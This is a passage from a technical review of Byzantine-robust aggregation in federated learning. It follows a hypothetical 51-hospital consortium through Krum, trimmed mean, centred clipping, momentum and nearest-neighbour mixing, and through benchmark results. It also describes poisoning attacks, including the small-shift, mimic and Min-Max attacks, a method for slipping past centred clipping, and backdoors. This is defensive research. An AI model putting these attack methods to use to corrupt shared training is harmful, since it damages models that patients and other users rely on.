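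Blanchard and colleagues stated the limit on noise in Krum's proposition itself and said that larger batches could satisfy it "to a certain extent". El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that a limit on noise has nothing to do with attackers, because training with unlimited noise would fail even without them. This is a weak defence of Krum's particular limit. Ordinary averaging over 51 honest clients works with much more noise than 4.3% of the gradient's length, because most of the noise cancels out.

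Critics reply that a guarantee is worth little if training almost never meets its condition. Some of the strongest criticism came from people who had designed the rules. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, who helped design Krum, wrote with Guirguis in the 2019 paper that Multi-Krum "does not seem to provide any practical guarantee". El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) wrote that the main weakness identified in current defences was their need for low variance relative to the gradient. A year later, Farhadkhani and colleagues, again including Guerraoui, wrote that the field "arguably rests on fragile foundations".

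The critics also have a point about how researchers presented the rules. In its introduction, the original Krum paper states that the rule is resilient and that training converges "assuming $2f + 2 < n$". The requirement on noise appears only later, with the theorem. Baruch and colleagues then described Krum and the trimmed mean as designed to withstand almost half of the clients. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) still introduces Krum as proved resistant when $f < n/2 - 1$. The same paper mentions GeoMed, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others. Researchers often treat GeoMed as resilient, although there is no formal proof that it is.

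Having 12 compromised hospitals out of 51 is well within Krum's limit on the number of attackers, but its guarantee also requires the variance condition to hold. Baruch and colleagues used the same numbers with a digit classifier, and in later runs that reproduced the classifier, it never met that condition.

The theorems still hold, as the defenders say. But the critics are right that they support the hospitals' security claim only if the condition on honest updates holds in the hospitals' own training. A security file that cites the proof and the number of attackers, but includes no measurement of the honest updates, omits half of the theorem's premise.

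The rule can still work when the variance condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Guerraoui and colleagues noted in 2021 that the literature had no necessary condition. Some of the measured runs did well without meeting the variance condition. For example, with 12 of 51 clients hostile, Bulyan lost only 1% of accuracy to the small shift on the digits when honest clients sent momentum, although none of the digit runs met the condition at any step.

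Krum's theorem gave no assurance at any step of these 394 runs, though that doesn't mean the rule failed in all of them. Any claim that the server was protected must rest on other evidence. Surviving two known attacks is useful evidence, but only about those attacks, and the main appeal of a proof was that it covered attacks nobody had thought of yet.

### How a sound theorem can fail to support the claim

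The inference from a correct theorem to "poisoning is controlled" failed in four ways, and the hospitals would have to check for each separately.

The first problem is that a condition of the proof isn't met, as with the reversed-mean attack on Krum. The hospitals can look for this by measuring the spread of their honest updates. The same problem arises when the proof covers a different rule, such as another version of the trimmed mean.

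A theorem's conclusion can also be too weak, even when every condition holds. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) explains that a strong attacker can let a resilient rule converge as proved but steer it to a bad local minimum. The bound for the median also permits steps in the wrong direction. Measuring the honest updates more carefully would not help here, because the theorem already applies and still allows the harm.

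Sometimes a theorem bounds the right quantity, but too loosely to be useful. For the trimmed mean and a model with a million parameters, the bound calculated earlier allows an error about 175 times as long as the gradient. The hospitals can discover this on paper by putting their own numbers into the full theorem instead of quoting its rate.

Finally, the theorem may not cover the harm. In the backdoor tests of Baruch and colleagues, the hostile updates stayed within 0.2 standard deviations of the estimated mean in every parameter. If the hospitals met Krum's condition, such updates would differ from that mean by less than 0.9% of the gradient's length. Meeting the condition would reduce how much the attackers could change in each round, but a theorem about average error doesn't limit the model's errors on the patients they chose.

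## Have newer rules and proofs answered the attacks?

A server that examines one round at a time cannot distinguish the small shift in Baruch and colleagues' attack from ordinary noise. In 2021 Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a fix that uses information from earlier rounds. Other researchers then replaced the variance condition with a guarantee that holds for any updates. Since 2023 much of the theory has dealt with clients whose data differ, as they would in the hospital consortium.

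### Why the server needs a memory

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a method that ignores which hospital sent each update can be left with a permanent error. An example with one parameter $x$ shows why. Suppose most hospitals send the update $\mu x$, which pulls the parameter towards 0, but in each round about five of the 51 send $\mu x - B$.

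All 51 hospitals may be honest, with each happening to draw an unusual batch of patients in one round out of ten. The true gradient is then $\mu x - B/10$, and the best model has $x = B/(10\mu)$. Alternatively, the unusual updates may all come from the same 12 compromised hospitals, which take turns sending them so that they look random. The best model then has $x = 0$.

A server that ignores who sent each update receives the same collection of values in both cases, so it computes the same model. In at least one case, this model is at least $B/(20\mu)$ from the best one. The honest noise in the first case has variance $s^2 = 0.09B^2$, so the excess error is at least $s^2/(72\mu)$, however long training lasts. A server that records who sent each update can tell the cases apart, because the unusual updates come from all the hospitals in one case and always from the same 12 in the other.

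This only works if the hostile clients stay the same, so Karimireddy, He and Jaggi suggest registering all participants in advance, which a hospital consortium would do anyway. Their theorem also requires $f \geq 4(1 + \log t)$ for a run of $t$ rounds, so 12 compromised hospitals satisfy it for only seven rounds. The theorem doesn't cover longer runs with so few attackers, and the evidence there comes from experiments with attacks.

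### Momentum and centred clipping

The repair has two parts, one at the clients and one at the server. Each honest client sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}$$

If the noise is independent from round to round, its variance falls to $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ of the original. The spread of the honest updates therefore shrinks to 23% at $\beta = 0.9$ and to 7% at $\beta = 0.99$. Attackers who hide a shift inside that spread have to make it 4 or 14 times smaller. If the gradient changes slowly, the honest signal stays about as strong. However, the average lags behind the current gradient.

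Most systems already use momentum, but they compute it at the server after aggregation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the order makes no difference for a plain average but matters for Krum or the median, because the rule's output already contains the shift by the time the server averages over rounds. They trained 440 models in 88 settings and report that computing momentum at the clients instead reduced the accuracy lost to the attacks by a factor of up to 11. Krum's variance condition still failed throughout 394 of the 400 runs under attack, so Krum's theorem cannot explain the improvement.

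The server's part of the repair is centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's aggregate $v$ and moves towards each update $x_i$, but by a limited distance:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

No client can move the result by more than $\tau/n$ in one step, and unlike Krum or the median, the rule uses every update to some extent.

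Karimireddy and colleagues prove that repeated clipping reduces the expected squared error to the order of $4{,}000\,(f/n)\,\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest updates. The proof covers at most 10% hostile clients, or five of the 51 hospitals. With five, the bound allows an error of about 28 times the honest spread. They say they did not try to optimise the constants.

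Their result for momentum is more general. It applies to any rule whose expected squared error is at most $c\,(f/n)\,\rho^2$ for some constant $c$. After $T$ rounds, and apart from constants, the average squared gradient is at most

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{f}{n}\right)}$$

This goes to zero as training continues, even without the variance condition. With 12 attackers, the expression in brackets is 13 times as large as with none, so reaching the same accuracy takes about 13 times as many rounds, not counting the constant $c$. The result holds only if all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

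In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost every case. Five of the clients were hostile, except in the reversed-mean attack, which used 11. But the attacks were not designed to defeat centred clipping.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* presented an attack in 2022 on centred clipping, in which the server clips updates towards the previous aggregate. Anyone who receives two successive models and knows the step size can work out that aggregate. The attackers place their updates close enough to it that clipping leaves them unchanged, and shift them at right angles to a reference direction. The paper reports accuracy losses of up to 33% in image classification and concludes that centred clipping gives a false sense of security.

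A rough calculation for the consortium shows how the bias builds up. Suppose the honest updates all lie within $\tau$ of the clipping point. In each round, 12 attackers push the aggregate by up to $12\tau/51$ in one direction, and the result becomes the next clipping point. The 39 honest hospitals pull the aggregate back more strongly the further it drifts from their mean, so it settles about $0.31\tau$ away. Client momentum cannot average out this error because it points the same way every round.

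Farhadkhani and colleagues found that centred clipping with $\beta = 0.99$ resisted the small shift but did much worse against clients with flipped labels. They also object that its proof requires the server to know the variance of the honest gradients to choose $\tau$.

### Measuring the error against the honest spread

Farhadkhani and colleagues proposed a definition that a researcher can check for a rule on paper, without knowing anything about the training run. A rule is a resilient averaging rule if, for any $n$ vectors and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

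$$\lVert F - \bar x_S \rVert \leq \lambda \max_{i,j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the group's mean. The server doesn't know which group is the honest one, so the bound has to hold for all of them. No rule can have a $\lambda$ below $f/(n-f)$, which is 0.31 for the consortium. Minimum-diameter averaging achieves 0.62, and a variant of Krum 2.2.

If the clients' data are alike, any such rule combined with client momentum makes the gradient shrink towards zero for every $f < n/2$. The honest clients' momentums draw closer together as training goes on, which leaves the attackers less room. In experiments with 5 of 15 clients hostile on digits and 5 of 25 on CIFAR-10, the resilient rules with $\beta = 0.99$ came close to the accuracy reached without attackers. Without momentum, the small shift still did serious damage.

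The maximum distance in this definition can depend on a single unusual hospital. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use the average spread instead. They call a rule $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for the same choices of vectors and groups,

$$\lVert F - \bar x_S\rVert^2 \leq \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar x_S\rVert^2$$

For Krum they obtain $\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$, or about 8.7 with 12 of 51 hospitals compromised. Bareilles and colleagues lowered this to 8.4 in 2026 with a short argument:

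1. Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so the average squared distance from it to its 39 nearest updates (counting itself) is no larger than the average for the honest updates. That average is at most twice the honest variance.
2. At least 27 of these 39 neighbours are honest, because only 12 hospitals are not.
3. The chosen update is therefore close to 27 honest updates, which cannot all be far from the honest mean. Combining the two distances gives $\kappa = (1+\sqrt2)^2 \cdot 39/27$.

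The original proof added up the limits for all 51 updates that Krum might have picked, and this argument avoids that sum. If the hospitals' data are alike, the expected output points in the right general direction whenever the honest spread is below $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ of the gradient's length. For Krum this limit is 34%, compared with 4.3% under the old condition. If the spread of a single-record gradient equals the gradient's length, each hospital needs 9 records per round instead of 552. Blanchard and colleagues had asked whether a better proof could relax their condition, and this one does so for a slightly modified version of Krum.

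Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, list the constants for the other rules.

| Rule, 12 of 51 clients hostile | Proven $\kappa$ | Direction guaranteed if the spread is below this share of the gradient's length |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 34% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 35% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 35% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.3 | 43% |
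| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 51% |
| Best conceivable rule | 0.44 | 150% |

The figure for Multi-Krum comes from Bareilles and colleagues' proof for the version that averages 39 updates. They also define an optimal coefficient $\kappa^*$, the smallest $\kappa$ that works for a given rule, because a proof may give a larger $\kappa$ than the rule needs. For the consortium, they place $\kappa^*$ between 1.79 and 8.4 for Krum and between 1.78 and 5.3 for Multi-Krum. These ranges overlap, so the theory does not yet show that Multi-Krum is the safer choice here.

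### The error floor

The definition holds for all vectors, so the honest updates no longer have to meet a condition before the guarantee applies. The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues does need a limit on how much the hospitals' data differ. Let $G^2$ be a bound on the average squared distance between a hospital's own gradient, computed from all of its records, and the honest average. If every hospital uses all its records in each round, then

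$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat x)\rVert^2 \leq 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(x_0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the honest hospitals' average error, $\mathcal{L}^*$ its lowest value and $L$ its smoothness. The theorem also tells the server which model to keep, namely the one at which the aggregate was shortest. The older result of Yin and colleagues for neural networks only promised that a good model would appear at some point.

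More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. For Krum, the guaranteed gradient length never falls below 5.9$G$. If the hospitals' data were alike, $G$ would be close to zero, and so would this floor.

No robust rule can avoid some worst-case error. Suppose 39 hospitals send 0 and 12 send 1. If the 12 are compromised, the 39 honest updates have no spread, and a robust rule must return exactly 0. But the 12 may instead be honest hospitals with unusual patients, while the compromised ones are among the 39 and behave normally. The honest mean is then 12/39, and the honest variance is $12 \cdot 27/39^2$. The updates are the same, so the rule still returns 0, and its squared error is 12/27 of the variance. This ratio is the lower bound $\kappa \geq f/(n-2f)$, which the attackers reach here without sending any false updates.

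Chen and colleagues extend the same example to a whole training run. For some error functions, any robust rule that converges leaves a squared gradient of at least $0.44\,G^2$ in the consortium. Telling the two cases apart would require information from outside the updates, such as an audit of the unusual hospitals.

### Hospitals with different patients

Attackers can exploit such differences. In the mimic attack, due to Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, all hostile clients copy the update of one honest client. Each copy is a valid update, so no filter can reject it. Under plain averaging, the copied hospital's update would make up 13 of the 51 updates averaged. Under Krum, if the hospitals' updates are all about equally far apart, the copied one is picked in every round because it has 12 copies at distance zero, and the model is trained on only one hospital's patients.

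The same researchers proposed bucketing as a remedy. The server puts the updates into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averages differ from one another less than single updates do, but one hostile member can spoil a whole group. Pairing the 51 hospitals gives 26 groups. The attackers might spoil 12 of them, and the original Krum needs at least 27 inputs to tolerate 12 bad ones. With groups of three, the attackers would on average spoil more than half of the groups.

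Allouah and colleagues avoid the random grouping. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the earlier example with seven clients, the honest ones sent 1, 3, 6, 7 and 8 and the hostile ones −20 and −40. The five nearest values to any honest update are the five honest ones, so mixing turns every honest update into 5, the honest mean. Both hostile values become −10. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean then all return 5, instead of the 6, 3 and 3.33 they returned before mixing.

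Mixing limits the damage from subtle attacks but cannot remove it, because a hostile update that falls among the honest ones would still enter the averages. Allouah and colleagues tested five attacks on a handwritten-digit task with 17 clients, four of them hostile. The clients had extremely uneven shares of the ten digits and sent momentum. The table shows each method's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. Without attackers, averaging reached 98.0%.

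| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing helped every rule, while bucketing made the geometric median worse. Mimic was one of the milder attacks. Krum by itself still reached 86.8% accuracy against it, but fell to about 10% under the small-shift and reversed-mean attacks. All these figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and a server without test data could not identify that point.

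The theory supports mixing less strongly than the experiments do. Allouah and colleagues prove that it changes a rule's coefficient to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1)$$

This bound has the best possible order when few clients are hostile. With 12 of 51 hospitals compromised, however, the first factor is 2.46, and mixing raises Krum's proven coefficient from 8.7 to 23.8. The formula improves on Krum's own bound only if at most five of the hospitals are compromised. Mixing may well help the consortium in practice, but the hospitals could not cite this bound as evidence.

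### What robustness costs when nobody attacks

Robust rules can lose accuracy even when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues showed this with 16 honest clients and a set of digit images in which each class was half as common as the one before. Each client computed its update from one image. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes. These three rules treated gradients from the eight rarer classes as outliers, but models trained with the trimmed mean or centred clipping learned those classes.

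Yang, Shi and Li presented a lower limit on this loss of accuracy at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, a rule built to tolerate $\hat f$ hostile clients must sometimes have a squared error of at least $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$ times the variance among honest clients, even if no client is hostile. The example with 39 zeros and 12 ones shows why. A rule that tolerates 12 attackers must return 0, although the mean of all 51 honest hospitals is 12/51. The squared error is 12/39, or 0.31, of the variance. When there are no attackers, the trimmed mean's squared error never exceeds this limit.

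Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to a server that misjudges the number of attackers. If there are $f$ attackers and the server prepares for a larger number $\hat f$, the coefficient is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

and they construct a rule that comes within a factor of 84 of it. If the consortium prepared for 25 compromised hospitals when only 12 were, the limit would rise from 0.44 to 1.79. Preparing for too few is worse, because for some rules, including the trimmed mean, the error then has no upper limit at all. The coordinate-wise median avoids this choice, since its formula does not contain $\hat f$.

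One experiment tested a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients. The attackers sent only random noise, which is a crude attack, so the results are better evidence of the setting's drawbacks than of the protection it provides.

| Attackers the server prepares for | None present, very different data | None present, similar data | Four present, very different data | Four present, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
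| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

Preparing for four attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points when the clients' data were similar and by 17.1 points when they were very different. Preparing for three attackers when there were four left the model close to guessing in one case and at 25.7% accuracy in the other. The consortium therefore has reason to plan for slightly too many compromised hospitals, but how much accuracy it loses by doing so depends on how much patients differ between hospitals.

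### Newer training methods

The training method Muon adjusts the update for each weight matrix so that it has roughly the same strength in all directions. For its robust version, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* proves convergence for clients with different data and again finds a floor. In its notation, $\zeta$ and $B$ describe how far honest gradients differ from their average: by at most $\zeta$ plus $B$ times the length of the true gradient. The part of the bound that never fades is

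$$\frac{4a\zeta}{1-4aB}$$

where $a$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. In the worst case, $a$ is at least one half, so the theorem needs $B$ to be below one half, and its floor is at least $2\zeta$.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, five of them hostile. In one test, the attacker tried four forged updates against the server's actual rule, a geometric median with bucketing, and sent the best one. Accuracy fell from 88.1% to 36.5%. Under plain averaging, the same procedure reduced it from 88.7% to 10.0%. The robust rule clearly helped, but an attacker who knew it and could test only four options still cut accuracy by more than half. Under milder attacks, averaging did as well as the robust rule or better.

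### Do robustness and learning conflict?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that no distance-based rule can fully succeed. Their theorem concerns a participant who can tell every harmful update from every harmless one by its distance to a reference point. They say this participant already knows which updates lead to a good model, so it could search for them alone, however slowly, and would have nothing to learn from the others.

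The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but the guarantees for the robust rules don't require one. They limit the damage from hostile updates that get through. The theorem's proof, which the paper only sketches, also assumes that recognising harmless updates takes the same knowledge as recognising useful ones, although an update can be harmless without being useful.

Their second argument applies more directly to the existing rules. An attacker who can move the model by a distance $\delta$ each round can move it by up to $\tau\delta$ in $\tau$ rounds. A smaller $\delta$ slows the attacker but also limits what honest clients can contribute. In their tests of a clipping rule on digits, a limit of 0.5 held back the attack, but the model learned nothing in 50 rounds even without attackers. A limit of 5 allowed fast learning but let the attackers take over.

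The bound $f/(n-2f)$ lets the hospitals quantify the same conflict. The other 39 hospitals could learn most from the 12 with unusual patients, but a rule that tolerates 12 attackers must be able to ignore those 12 hospitals.

### Which ways of failing remain?

The old guarantees failed because training did not meet a condition of the theorem, the conclusion was too weak, the bound was too loose, or the theorem did not cover the harm. The newer rules and proofs address these problems to very different degrees.

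| Repair | Unmet condition | Weak conclusion | Loose bound | Harm not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client momentum | solved if clients' data are alike | partly solved, as steady shifts become smaller | not solved | not solved |
| Centred clipping | solved for up to 10% hostile clients | not solved | not solved | not solved |
| $(f,\kappa)$-robustness | solved | partly solved, but a floor remains | much improved for Krum | not solved |
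| Nearest-neighbour mixing | solved | lower floor if few clients are hostile | worse on paper for 12 of 51 | not solved |

The clearest progress is on the unmet condition. A wide spread among the honest updates now weakens Krum's guarantee instead of cancelling it. The hospitals still have to measure how much their gradients differ, $G$, to know how weak the guarantee is.

The theorems still bound the length of a gradient, so a model can satisfy them and diagnose badly. The constants also remain large. When each hospital uses a random batch and sends momentum, the floor proved by Allouah and colleagues is $36\kappa G^2$ instead of $4\kappa G^2$. Their bound also implies that Krum with 12 attackers needs about 2,650 times as many rounds as averaging with no attackers to make the noise term equally small. If the hospitals train locally for several steps before reporting, the floor in Chen and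 colleagues' theorem is $90\kappa G^2$. For Krum that is a gradient length of 28$G$, while the proven minimum for any rule is 0.67$G$. Real training may be far better than these bounds, but the hospitals would have to show this by experiment.

None of these repairs extends the convergence theorems to backdoors. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem, and only the much narrower certificates for individual predictions address them. The theorems also do not protect particular groups of patients from an untargeted attack. In another test of the robust version of Muon, an adaptive attack lowered average accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the class the model recognised worst fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

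Raynal and Troncoso found a medical example of the same problem. They trained a diabetes classifier with ten participants, two of them hostile, using Multi-Krum and two clipping rules. Under attack, all three models classified every patient as healthy. Most people in the test data did not have diabetes, so the error rate still settled at 32%. This matched the best result in the study whose set-up Raynal and Troncoso had copied, which made the defence appear to have worked.

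## How far do the laboratory attacks carry over to deployed systems?

Researchers have tested the newer rules, like the older ones, almost entirely in simulations. Most of the best-known attack experiments, from 2018 to 2021, used small networks trained on small images, such as MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs, with 10 to 100 clients. Usually 10% to 25% of the clients were hostile, though in some tests nearly half were. In the attacks on general accuracy, every client took part in every round, and the attackers could often see all the honest updates.

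Some of these choices make attacks look too weak. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers that propose defences. About 30% used only MNIST, an easy task on which models stay fairly accurate even under attack. About half used identically distributed data, and about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Small networks probably also make defences look stronger, because the distance that Krum tolerates grows with the number of parameters.

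Laboratory experiments can overstate the strength of attacks by including too many hostile clients and having them take part in every round. This matters most for cross-device systems, in which thousands to billions of phones are enrolled and a small random sample takes part in each round. Only 24% of the surveyed papers tested such a system.

### How many phones can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who had designed the Min-Max attack, wrote *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) with two Google researchers to examine which attacks are realistic. They use Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, as an example. It has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones.

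They distinguish two kinds of attacker. One breaks into the phone's software and can send any update, like a Byzantine client. The other only feeds false records to software that otherwise works normally. They think the first could control at most about 0.01% of the clients, and the second up to about 0.1%.

These rates come from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, since nobody has counted compromised phones. The reasoning behind them is economic. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or infect other people's, avoid malware scanners, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. The same engineers could earn more by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, which the proofs assume is honest.

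The cost of an attack depends on how many phones it needs, so assuming that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of them is more realistic for some networks than for others. At $25 each, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. In a network of a million phones, even 1% would cost only $250,000, not counting the engineers or the effort of enrolling the phones.

### The tests at realistic rates

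Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging, norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against six attacks. They used the small shift, the optimised attack of Fang and colleagues, the tailored attack from 2021, two kinds of label flipping and a new attack. In the new attack, hostile clients train the model to do worse on honest data, then scale the resulting update to do the most damage the aggregation rule allows. The table shows the accuracy under plain averaging.

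| Task | Clients | Clients per round | No attack | False records, 0.1% of clients | Any update, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Under the other three rules, no attack at these rates lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Even with 1% of the clients hostile, the loss was below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1% of the clients sent arbitrary updates, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm clipping.

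Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that defences needing little computation are enough for deployed systems. Norm clipping protected about as well as the provably robust rules, and its computation grows in proportion to the number of clients, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair of clients' updates. Limiting how many records each client may contribute was also highly effective against false records.

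The figures for plain averaging are less reliable. For handwriting, the paper's introduction reports a loss of 10 points from arbitrary updates and 2 from false records, but its results section gives about 2 and 5. A rate of 0.01% would mean a tenth of a hostile client among the 1,000 in the CIFAR-10 test, so it cannot describe a fixed group of attackers.

The scoring also favours averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by its best accuracy in any round, so a model that collapses late still gets a good score. Against averaging, the attacker multiplies its update by as much as $10^{20}$, and they acknowledge that one update of this size is enough to poison the model completely. In the handwriting test, the server would receive about 2.5 hostile updates over 500 rounds, with the first arriving after about 200 rounds on average.

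They also note that real systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At the same rate of 0.01%, about 39% of such rounds would include at least one hostile client, and these clients would soon ruin the model if the server averaged updates without limiting their size. Unlike the result for norm clipping, the favourable result for averaging therefore depends on the small number of clients sampled per round in these tests.

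Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, later simulated a larger system with 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. The server sampled 50 of them in each of 1,500 rounds. The attack had no effect on plain averaging. This result supports the earlier finding, but it too covers only small samples.

### A few organisations instead of many phones

The rates of 0.01% and 0.1% cannot occur in a small consortium. *FedSecurity* (2023), a benchmark of attacks and defences, uses ten clients by default because federations of businesses typically have fewer than ten. One compromised member out of ten is a rate of 10%, and one of the 51 hospitals is a rate of about 2%.

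Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that arbitrary updates are not a practical threat when the participants are institutions, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. In this setting, they therefore tested only attacks in which customers or patients supply false records and honest institutions train on them. With 50 institutions, these attacks had a negligible effect on accuracy even under plain averaging.

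The hospitals can apply this result to patients or data suppliers who submit false records, but not to a compromised hospital. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that compromise of this kind is unlikely, though a shared software vendor would weaken that argument. If the consortium accepts the argument, it has little need for a robust rule. Planning for 12 compromised members means rejecting the argument, and the consortium then cannot cite the low losses from the phone simulations.

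The argument about cost has also drawn a reply from Mouri and colleagues, who describe malware that could reach phones through a malicious app or a software update and act independently on each one. This removes the cost of coordinating the phones but not of infecting them. To match the hostile share in their experiments, the malware would have to infect 200,000 phones in a network of a million.

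Low rates of compromise are much less reassuring for backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues study only untargeted attacks, but note in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. In the Reddit experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker controlling 0.01% of users, the rate judged realistic here, reached a mean success rate of 50% under plain averaging.

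### Fifteen attacks and seventeen defences under one setup

Attack papers often use different networks, data and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences under common conditions. They used two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), with data either similar or uneven across clients, and two training methods, in which clients either take a single step per round or train for longer. This makes 2,040 combinations. Every client took part in every round, so the setting is closer to the hospitals than to a phone network.

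The table shows averages over these conditions. Accuracy is measured under the eight untargeted attacks, and success under the seven targeted ones, most of which are backdoors. Success is the share of chosen inputs that the model misclassified as the attacker intended. DnC is the defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside Min-Max. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates furthest along it.

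| Defence | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
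| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

On the digits, Krum, Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all did worse than plain averaging, as the classic rules had in several tests by Baruch and colleagues. Norm clipping protected accuracy better than those four on both data sets but hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks. When the clients' data were uneven, FLTrust, which uses trusted data, kept an average accuracy of about 80% under untargeted attacks, compared with about 66% for the next best defences.

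Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of hostile clients on MNIST, using 5, 10 and 24 out of 50. As the number rose from 5 to 24, accuracy fell by about 35 points under Krum, about 20 under FLAME, and only about one under FLTrust and DnC.

The benchmark reproduces some of the earlier results. The reversed mean was again strong against Krum and the coordinate-wise rules but did less harm overall. The effect of the small shift depended heavily on how much honest updates differed. When clients took a single step per round on MNIST, average accuracy under this attack was 88.7% if their data was similar but 31.6% if it was uneven. Under Min-Max, the corresponding figures were 87.2% and 27.6%.

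On CIFAR-10, however, the small shift lowered the average accuracy only from 71.2% to 70.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the formula for $z$, which gave values too small to do harm. With 10 hostile clients among 50, for example, it gives about 0.25, far below the shifts that Baruch and colleagues had used. Min-Max was also much milder than in 2021. With similar data and one step per round, it lowered the defences' accuracy by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 14 to 41 points for the classic rules in the original tests. This comparison is rough because the new average includes stronger defences and the networks differ.

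Random noise was among the most damaging attacks on CIFAR-10, although it had barely affected most aggregation rules in the tests by Fang and colleagues. The result is an average across defences, many of which have no robust way to discard extreme values, so it is weak evidence about the median or Krum.

Krum's good results against backdoors may also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. In most of its targeted attacks, hostile clients train on altered images or enlarge their updates, and Krum tends to reject such updates. But the attack that Fenaux and colleagues designed for Krum needed only one hostile client. The benchmark also has no attack designed specifically for FLTrust or DnC, so their good scores do not show that they would withstand one.

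### Random selection and weaker attackers

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested attacks under conditions they consider practical. The server picks ten of 100 clients at random in each round, 1% to 10% of all clients are hostile, and attackers see only one another's updates. Clients differ in their data, computing power and connections. The tasks cover images, text and tabular data, and the score is an average over the last tenth of training.

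Under these conditions, the attacks became less stable and depended more on the data set. Several that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, which would make a backdoor easier to notice. The server used plain averaging throughout, so the study measures the danger of undefended attacks and does not test the robust rules.

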